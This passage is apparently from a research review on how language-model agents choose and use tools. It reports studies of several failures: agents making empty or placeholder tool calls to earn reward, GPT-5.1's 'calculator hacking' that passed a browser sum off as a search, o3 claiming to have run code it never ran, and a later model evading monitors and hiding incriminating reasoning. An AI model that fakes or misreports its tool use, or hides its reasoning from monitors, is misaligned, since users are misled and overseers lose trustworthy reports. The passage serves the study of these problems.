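| OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| An example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

A benchmark that measures only accuracy would barely detect this shift. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 81% of cases when the copies were identical and in 79% with the strongest single edit. With identical copies, it called the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

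Real tools that do the same job show similar imbalances. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group. They presented each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. Their measure of bias is half the total gap between the actual shares and an equal split:

δ = ½ × Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|

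P_i is the share of choices that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. With five tools, δ is 0 for an equal split and 0.8 if one tool gets every call. The average δ for tool identity ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average δ for list position ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3-235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Models generally relied more on position when they did not strongly favour a particular tool.

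Scrambling the descriptions shifted choices more than scrambling the names did, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect. This is compatible with the large parameter effects that Li and colleagues found, because they changed the parameters' names and structure.

Choosing the first of two identical tools doesn't harm the user, though it may be unfair to a provider who is paid per call. To even out the choices, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list every tool that could do the job, then picked one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the two bias measures fell from 0.38 to 0.09. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of suitable ones. Random choice also ignores differences in speed, price and reliability, so it makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable.

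### Praise for a tool that is too limited

Praise does more harm when the praised tool can't do the job. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini with phrases that make no checkable claim, such as "world-class". Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

Neither model chose a praised tool that lacked the necessary language or regional coverage, but both sometimes chose one with a numeric limit that was too low for the task. Nano chose a tool with too low a limit in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. When a user needed to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data, and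 nano's averages cover just four applications, so the pattern needs further testing.

Moving the limits into separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's rate of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Warning models about commercial partners was less reliable. In an exploratory study of five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded clearly.

A model's preference for a position can also change between tasks. In Wang's tests with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool in only 21% of trials. In the order-placing task that Li and colleagues used, it always chose the first tool when the two differed only in name or description. A developer therefore can't correct the bias by always moving a tool to the same position, but can randomise the order of the tools.

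### Stored preferences that change an argument

If a user likes to fly economy, a travel assistant has good reason to put "economy" in the cabin-class argument of a booking tool, but not to choose an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied cases like the second, in which an agent chooses the right tool but an irrelevant memory changes an argument. The schema allows the new value, so the call can run without an error.

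In one scenario, an agent has to merge a large product catalogue and has a stored memory that the user skims novels. The agent may then set `validation_mode` to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", although the user's reading habits have nothing to do with how carefully the agent should check the data.

The benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios covering five traits, such as impatience and frugality, in seven professional fields. The researchers ran each scenario without personal memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that revealed the trait. They measured the share of important arguments whose values became worse than those chosen without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that revealed the trait.

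These are worst-case rates and don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use, because a model had revised the scenarios over as many as four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, though, so the drift wasn't due to a quirk of that one model.

Some of the memories also shared words with the tool's options. The researchers replaced them with memories from other scenarios about the same trait that shared no words with the request or options. The effect relative to neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. So more than half of the effect for GPT-5.4 had depended on memories tailored to the task.

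Real tools have similar arguments. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as vulnerable. Test scenarios built for 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk changed a new software project's visibility from private to public, even though US health-privacy law covered its code.

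The memories shifted Llama-3.3-70B's activations (its internal numerical states) in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait. Shifting them the opposite way restored the correct value in 49 of 66 drifted calls. A remark about the user's private life apparently affected the model somewhat like an instruction for the task.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced how often it chose worse values from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. A separate model that filtered memories before the call removed every misleading one from MemDrift, where the memories are unrelated to the task by design. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for planning meals because it implies a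 vegetarian diet. A filter that checks only for obvious connections could easily discard it.

### Which biases come from tool training

In the clearest training experiment, Blankenstein and colleagues continued Qwen3-8B's pretraining on about 3.5 million tokens of prose about one language-detection tool, with no recorded calls. The model then chose that tool from a group of five 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. Training on text about a tool can therefore change how often a model chooses it. But the model still chose the tool less often than an equal share of 20%, so the extra text only reduced its underuse.

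The origin of structural alignment bias is unknown, because Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it comes from general pretraining or tool training. Two of the models they tested, Watt-Tool and ToolACE-2.5, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they made wrong calls on 10.5% and 40.7% of SABEval's basic items, respectively. Later training evidently has a large effect on the bias, although it could have strengthened the bias in ToolACE-2.5 or weakened it in Watt-Tool.

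Training without tools can also lead a model to make calls it shouldn't. According to *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning on tool use made a model more likely to invent or misuse tools when it had no tool or only an unsuitable one. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems without tools had a similar effect, so overfitting to tool-use data can't fully explain the increase.

A preference for certain positions may also predate tool training, since language models are sensitive to the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. Tajdini and colleagues' argument about interface shortcuts would explain why such a preference survives training on a fixed interface, but not how it began.

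The AgentRobustBench results suggest that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was vulnerable to misleading descriptions before its further tool training, though its original training may have included some tool use.

Dabas and colleagues suspect that memory-induced drift comes from training that rewards personalised answers and rarely penalises irrelevant ones. They suggest adding examples like MemDrift's to training, but they haven't yet tested whether this reduces drift.

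## How does training produce tool calls whose results are ignored?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to call tools and ignore what they return. This can happen when the reward depends on the form of the calls and on the final answer, but not on whether the answer came from the results. A model that can already answer the question can then get full reward by making a well-formed search call and ignoring the results.

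### Full reward for an empty search

A search agent answers questions by querying the web or another source, reading the results and searching again if it needs to. The usual reward for training one is

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

R_format is the format reward, either 1 or 0. R_answer measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the format counts.

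Suppose λ is 0.2 and a model makes four attempts to say which river flows through the capital of Austria.

| Attempt | What the model does | R_format | R_answer | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches for the river, reads "Danube" in a result and gives that answer | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| B | Searches for the word "information", finds nothing useful and answers "Danube" from memory | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
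| C | Searches for the river, misreads a result and answers "Inn" | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.77 |
| D | Writes a malformed call and never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 |

The last column is the GRPO advantage, calculated from the group's mean reward of 0.55 and standard deviation of 0.46. A and B have the same advantage, so training encourages the empty search as strongly as the useful one. It discourages C, in which the model relied on the search but misread the results. When a model can answer a question from memory, ignoring the results may even be safer.

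Under this formula, an answer from memory could score 1 with or without an empty search, so the formula alone doesn't explain why a model would make one. An empty call increases the reward only if the required format includes a call or the developers add a bonus for using tools.

*PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) named this behaviour tool-call hacking, meaning "superficially correct tool calls without genuinely using the retrieved evidence". One sign is that the agent comes to use only a few of its tools. Another is that its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return, so its answer should stay the same if someone changes the evidence. In a related case, called calculator hacking, a deployed OpenAI model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

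### Collapse onto web search

Ma and colleagues looked for the first sign in DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with only format and answer rewards. It can search the web and open pages in a browser. They also trained DeepResearcher+, a version with a third tool that looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The table shows how these agents, and one trained with the researchers' own method, Proof-of-Use, divided their calls among their tools on 1,000 questions.

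| Agent | Web search | Browser | Knowledge graph | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | 11.6% | not available | 0.52 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 0.36 |
| Proof-of-Use | 51.8% | 20.7% | 27.5% | 1.47 |

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls. If p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy H is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1.58 if three tools get equal shares. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally used tools that would produce the same entropy. That number is 1.3 for DeepResearcher+ and 2.8 for the Proof-of-Use agent.

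An agent can have low entropy in its tool choices without hacking. If web search is the best source for most questions, an efficient agent will use it for most questions. But an agent that picks tools at random will have high entropy even if it never reads a result.

Other details make efficiency a less likely explanation. Web search returns only titles, addresses and short excerpts, and the browser is for reading the pages themselves, but DeepResearcher+ almost stopped opening pages. DeepResearcher also kept nearly the same pattern of calls when the researchers changed the subject of the questions and the available tools, whereas an efficient agent should adapt. Ma and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whichever tool earns reward early, and the agent gradually stops using the others.

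The further collapse in DeepResearcher+ did little measurable harm, though. DeepResearcher+ scored 37.1 and 42.4 on two sets of biomedical questions, compared with 38.9 and 42.1 for DeepResearcher. Ma and colleagues describe it as notably worse on both sets, but it scored slightly higher on the second.

### How Proof-of-Use rewards the use of evidence

Proof-of-Use requires the agent to state which evidence it relies on, then rewards statements that pass certain checks. It works as follows:

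1. **Identifiers.** Every page or passage that a tool returns carries an identifier.
2. **Verdict.** Before the agent reasons about a result, it must declare whether the result was helpful and list the identifiers of the evidence it is using, if any.
3. **Citation reward.** A step earns +1 if the declaration is well formed, the identifiers exist, and the verdict and citations agree. A "yes" needs at least one identifier and a "no" must have none. Any other declaration earns −1. The agent receives the average over its steps.
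4. **Altered-evidence reward.** The training program picks a step with a valid declaration and changes the evidence. After a "yes", it replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and the reward is the drop in the probability that the model gives to "yes". After a "no", it inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is the rise in that probability.
5. **Answer-support reward.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the answer follows from the cited evidence and gives 0, ½ or 1. The program averages this score with the match between the agent's answer and the correct one.

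If the agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the real passages and 0.2 with unrelated ones, the altered-evidence reward is 0.7. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02.

An earlier version of the paper gives the three parts equal weight:

R = (R_citation + R_altered + R_answer) / 3

An attempt with an invalid overall format gets −1. The revised version changes the mixture during training.

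Proof-of-Use also changes which text the model learns from. Developers of search agents usually exclude retrieved text from the training calculation because the model didn't write it. Proof-of-Use includes the passages the agent cited, which is meant to tie the agent's reasoning more closely to them.

### Earning the new rewards without using the evidence

Each of these rewards checks something a program can observe, and an agent may be able to satisfy them without basing its answer on the evidence. The Danube example shows when the remedy works. Attempts A and B are the same as before. In attempt E, the model searches properly and correctly marks a passage about the Danube as helpful, but answers from memory.

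| Part of the reward | A: uses the search | B: makes an empty search | E: cites the passage, answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered evidence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average of answer support and correctness | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

B now earns less than A because the judge finds no evidence for its answer, though it loses nothing on citations because it honestly reports that its search didn't help. But E earns as much as A, because the altered-evidence reward depends on whether the agent's *verdict* changes with the passages, not on whether its *answer* does. An agent can therefore learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory.

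This loophole matters less when the model remembers a wrong answer and the evidence is right, because E then loses both the answer-support points and the correctness points. The habit of answering from memory goes unpenalized mainly on questions where memory and evidence agree, but it could still do harm later, when a fact has changed since training.

The citation reward is the easiest to satisfy superficially. An agent that always declares "no" and cites nothing earns +1 at every step. The altered-evidence reward discourages this by giving nothing for a verdict that never changes. But the formula does not penalise an agent for citing all five passages that a search returns. The agent may even gain from doing so, because the program then replaces all five with unrelated text, which lowers the probability of "yes" further than if some helpful passages had remained.

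### What the experiments measure

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require several facts to answer. They tested it on 3,197 questions from these two collections and five others. They compared it with systems that retrieve information without special training and with agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as Search-R1, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher. The table compares it with DeepResearcher, usually the strongest of these, using F1 (the overlap in words with the correct answer) and the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

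| Test set | F1: DeepResearcher | F1: Proof-of-Use | Judge: DeepResearcher | Judge: Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Natural Questions | 39.6 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.2 |

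Proof-of-Use has the higher judge score on all seven sets, but a lower F1 on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. A version of Search-R1 also has a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA (55.9). On the two biomedical sets, where Proof-of-Use had a search tool absent from its training, it scored 45.6 and 48.7, well above both versions of DeepResearcher.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their model on recorded GPT-5 runs, keeping only those with valid citations and three to ten steps. The agents also had different tools.

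The ablations show more clearly that the rewards help the agent answer questions, but they do not show that its answers depend on the evidence. Without the answer-support reward, training became unstable and performance collapsed late in the run. Altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score, but required much more computation.

The most direct evidence on whether the agents depend on tool results is a single example. Ma and colleagues replaced the content of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent called the result unhelpful and switched to another tool. They report the same contrast across questions and steps but give no rate. Even a high rate would show only that the agent can detect an empty result, which the model in attempt E could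 also do.

### Code that does nothing and results that lose the argument

Ma and colleagues argue that tools for code and mathematics are less exposed to tool-call hacking. This is plausible because a broken program usually returns an error, whereas a pointless search usually returns something that looks like a result, although a program can also run without an error and still do nothing.

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, saw a model learn to write such programs. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images, to solve problems by writing Python. With no reward for using tools, the model often wrote faulty code early on and gradually stopped writing any. When the researchers added a bonus for writing code, the model at first wrote correct programs that ran, but it ended up writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only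 placeholder comments. As in the search example, an empty call earned more reward than no call. Hong and colleagues solved the problem by fine-tuning the model on recorded examples of useful code before reinforcement learning. Rewards for accuracy and format were then enough.

A model can also run a useful program and then reject its result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, describe a problem whose answer is 17. The model reasoned its way to 18 and gave that as its answer, even though its code returned 17.

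Researchers used a language model to examine more than 32,000 attempts by mathematics agents that could run Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the agent's reasoning and the code's output disagreed, and in more than half of these conflicts the agent went with its reasoning. That can be sensible, since the code may be wrong, but for each of four models on each of four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the agent rejected correct output. For a model that solves 80% of its problems, 15% of the errors would be 3% of all problems.

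Some of these errors can be avoided without further training. Xu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each token of its code. If the average confidence was high, they inserted an instruction to accept the result, and otherwise an instruction to reconsider. Average accuracy over five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. A model's confidence while writing code evidently helps indicate whether to trust the result, but the model doesn't use this information well by itself.

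A model that overrules a correct result may still have written the code to use that result, so this isn't quite tool-call hacking. The models had learned to use code through reinforcement learning, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare them with versions from before that training, so the habit of overruling results could predate it.

Models can also trust code too much. According to *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), 36.0% of wrong answers came from code that ran but had faulty logic. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found that a code tool raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points but made the reasoning behind the answers worse, because models used the output in place of an argument. Rewarding models simply for following their tools would reduce the errors that Xu and colleagues found but could easily make this overreliance worse.

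### Image crops that don't affect the answer

Ignored results are easiest to measure with image tools. Many models that accept images can request an enlarged crop of a picture. In the V* benchmark, models have to find a small object in a large picture and answer a question about it, so a correct crop should show that object.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether the image crops behind correct answers on the V* benchmark showed anything the question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of the correct answers from the model DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner. The models gave their other correct answers after cropping the wrong parts of the image.

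Even a crop that shows the right part of the picture may have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also blanked out the crops, replaced them with noise or other parts of the picture, or removed them. These changes altered DeepEyes's answer in 4.7% to 5.8% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner's in 1.0% to 4.2%.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran a similar test on more models. The table shows accuracy on V* without the tool, with the tool, and with a tool that secretly returned random crops. The last column is the share of attempts in which the researchers classed the crops as having no effect.

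| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | "No effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 34.6% |

DeepEyes scored the same with real crops, random crops and no tool. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by only 2.1 points and Thyme's by only 1.0 point.

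Random crops lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 61 points, even though crops had no effect in 71% of attempts. This is partly because the model often detected that a crop was not the one it had requested and tried again, and it reached the limit on calls in 59% of attempts. When the researchers made models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. The retries clearly show that the model was processing the bad crops.

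The "no effect" label also covers several situations. The researchers measured the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. They labelled an attempt "no effect" if this gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop raised it by at least 0.01 more than an unrelated crop did. The first condition was the more common one for Qwen3-VL-8B, which often didn't need the crop. The second also includes crops that did affect the model, by pushing it towards a wrong answer.

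For DeepEyes, the same measure gives stronger evidence that the model ignores its crops. Calls that returned the real crop raised the gap by an average of 0.412, and calls that returned an unrelated crop raised it by 0.359. About 87% of the increase therefore came from making the call, regardless of what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop raised the gap by 0.200 and the unrelated crop by 0.001, so nearly all of the increase came from the crop's content.

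*Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites another experiment, in which removing the intermediate images often changed several models' scores only slightly. Pixel-Reasoner, however, scored noticeably lower on V* and on a benchmark of very large images. But Hou and colleagues found only small changes for the same model on V*, so the size of the effect probably depends on how researchers remove the images.

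### How much the reward explains

Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that training on final answers alone causes these failures, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the crop. Testing this would require training copies of a model that differ only in their reward.

Hou and colleagues started several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model increasingly answered without using the image tool. Their method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, adds a reward for each tool result that a judge considers useful for the question. The resulting model, CodeV, kept using the tool and averaged 69.7 on perception tasks, compared with 67.5 for the model trained with the accuracy reward alone. On V*, CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, but CodeV combined a correct answer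 with a relevant crop in 68.0% of cases, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes.

The training reward came from a very similar judgement, so the increase in relevant crops is unsurprising. The tests with altered crops are better evidence, because CodeV's training didn't include them. CodeV changed its later tool calls in 24% to 51% of cases, whereas DeepEyes almost never did. But CodeV changed its final answer in only 8% to 10%. Hou and colleagues report that it often switched to reasoning without the image tool and reached the same answer. Its tool calls, like the verdicts in Proof-of-Use, became much more sensitive to the evidence than its answers did.

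These runs also suggest that an accuracy reward alone is more likely to lead a model to make no calls than empty ones. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, empty code appeared only after they added a bonus for calls, which they took from the training of DeepEyes. When DeepEyes uses the tool, it nearly always makes a single crop, and the crop barely matters. This resembles the single block of comments, but nobody has retrained DeepEyes without the bonus to check whether the bonus is the cause.

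Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always make tool use meaningless. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B a crop tool and trained them with a reward only for correct answers. They tested each model with and without the tool throughout training. By their measure, more than 70% of the change in performance also appeared without the tool, so the models had mostly improved at answering from the original picture. Training without the tool produced almost the same accuracy in tool-free tests.

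The researchers then examined 269 questions that the models got right only after using the tool. In 93% of these cases for Qwen3-VL and 63% for Qwen2.5-VL, human and AI reviewers agreed that the crop had helped in the way a person would expect. Qwen3-VL had learned to use the crop tool before this training, and Qwen2.5-VL hadn't. These figures exclude calls that ended in a wrong answer. Among 99 such calls by Qwen2.5-VL, 52 had the wrong crop, and another 37 had a crop that clearly showed the evidence the model needed.

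Ma, Zhang and colleagues added a simple bonus for calling the tool. The bonus mainly changed how often the models called the tool and didn't produce lasting improvement on the questions they couldn't answer without it.

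## What happens when a deployed model misreports its tool use?

When a deployed model misreports its tool use, users get an answer that seems to come from a search or a calculation, and they usually can't tell that it doesn't. The models that ignored their searches and image crops in the training experiments were research models, but OpenAI has found related behaviour in ChatGPT and published estimates of how often it occurs.

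### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reached ChatGPT users in November 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it as the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they know of in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

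In an invented example, a user asks when a museum opens on Saturday. The model sends the browser the sum 17 + 25, receives 42, and gives the opening hours from memory as though it had looked them up. The call is valid, the tool works and the hours may be right, but the reply falsely implies that the model checked them. If the user had asked for a sum, the calculation would be useful, but a reply that implied a search would still be misleading.

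Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 has the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour compared in OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. A reward that is the same for a real search and an empty one could teach a model to do this, but Williams and colleagues don't identify which fault in training caused it.

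GPT-5.1 Thinking was also more deceptive overall than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception rates of 7.7% and 1.6%, respectively, in samples of real traffic. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) These figures cover several kinds of deception, including false claims about tools, invented facts, overconfidence and reward hacking. OpenAI doesn't break them down by type, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from less calculator hacking.

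### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues wanted to find such behaviour before a model's release. Their method, deployment simulation, tests a new model on conversations that users had with the previous one:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
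3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and treat that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same counting procedure to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking acted as the grader and looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For misaligned behaviour, the grader could also read the new model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

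Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests.

### What the audit found and the forecast missed

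Williams and colleagues say the automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It used conversations from GPT-5, which didn't show this behaviour, so the search could find a behaviour absent from the original replies.

But the test was retrospective, and the researchers already knew about calculator hacking. They call the result limited evidence that the search is sensitive enough, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. When they audited real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, they found no other new kinds of misbehaviour.

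GPT-5.4 was a harder test of the forecasts. The researchers had improved their method in the meantime, so they settled their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use. The table shows the behaviours most closely related to tools and unfinished work, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
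|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The first row is one of the method's best results. False reports about tool results more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

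The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst in the GPT-5.4 study. The researchers measure error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

For calculator hacking, this ratio is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

Two things could have caused the error. GPT-5.4's users may have asked different questions from GPT-5.2's, or the replay may have differed from the real ChatGPT environment. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If r(5.4) is its rate in real use and r(5.4→5.2) its rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, then

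r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The first factor on the right reflects differences in the environment, and the second reflects differences in the conversations. The paper reports that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

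Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. A habit involving one tool could plausibly depend on how the software presents that tool. But the same replay predicted false reports about tool results almost perfectly, so the mismatch didn't affect all tool-related behaviour equally.

The evidence is against a more worrying explanation, that GPT-5.4 recognised the replay and behaved better because of it. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test at similar rates in the forecast (2.7 of every 100,000 replies) and in real use (2.2). However, it could have noticed the replay without mentioning it.

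An unrealistic replay can also cause the search to miss a new behaviour. The researchers assume that the search will find any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In 200,000 replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 gives about 70 cases, but a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 gives only three or four. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the search could easily have missed it in a replay of that size.

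Across all the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Calculator hacking contributed heavily to that result. Without it, the method and that assumption would have scored almost the same under the study's scoring rule.

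### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents because a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Researchers usually can't recreate all of those files and services exactly. They also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the results that the tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had several aids:

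- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for an identical call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers gave a version of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids. When the simulator had all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

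A simulation can look realistic to a judge and still change how often a model misbehaves, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding tasks. Its rates of misaligned behaviour in the replays were similar to those in real use, and OpenAI says they were "just about" within the margins of error.

This is good evidence that the method can work for coding agents, but it doesn't show that simulated tools would correct the forecast for calculator hacking, which happens with ChatGPT's browser tool. Coding tasks may be easier to simulate than web searches, because the simulator can run many commands in a copy of the code, whereas the web keeps changing.

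### After GPT-5.1

Whatever made calculator hacking rarer in GPT-5.2 did not eliminate it, and in GPT-5.4 it occurred in about one reply in 2,800.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes the measure "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The card describes this as a deceptive behaviour that earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, so it is almost certainly calculator hacking. Before release, OpenAI estimated how often it would occur by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations, and took the results as evidence that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. In real use, calculator hacking and false reports about tool results were each more than three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Both were still rare, so whether the prediction was wrong depends on what counts as "very significant", but a reader of the card would probably not have expected increases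 that large.

Deceiving users remained a concern in the next model. The alignment problems its system card describes with ordinary prompts mostly involve deception, according to thezvi in *GPT 5.5*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is limited evidence about calculator hacking, a minor fault in ordinary chat. OpenAI also now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools outside the company.

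Monitoring may be getting harder, however. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. Calculator hacking should be easier to detect than some other kinds of deception, because the sum sent to the browser appears in the log even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

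### Claims about tools that never ran

In calculator hacking, the model calls a tool but gives a false impression of what the call did. A model can also claim to have used a tool it never called. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it any tools. The model still claimed to have run code, in some cases on a laptop.

OpenAI released o3 with web browsing and Python, which the model could use while reasoning. In that setting, "I ran the code" would often be true. The model may have learned to say this after solving certain kinds of problems and kept saying it without the tools, much as the agent trained with persistent variables kept using them after the program began to wipe them. This would explain false claims about running code, but not false claims about using a laptop.

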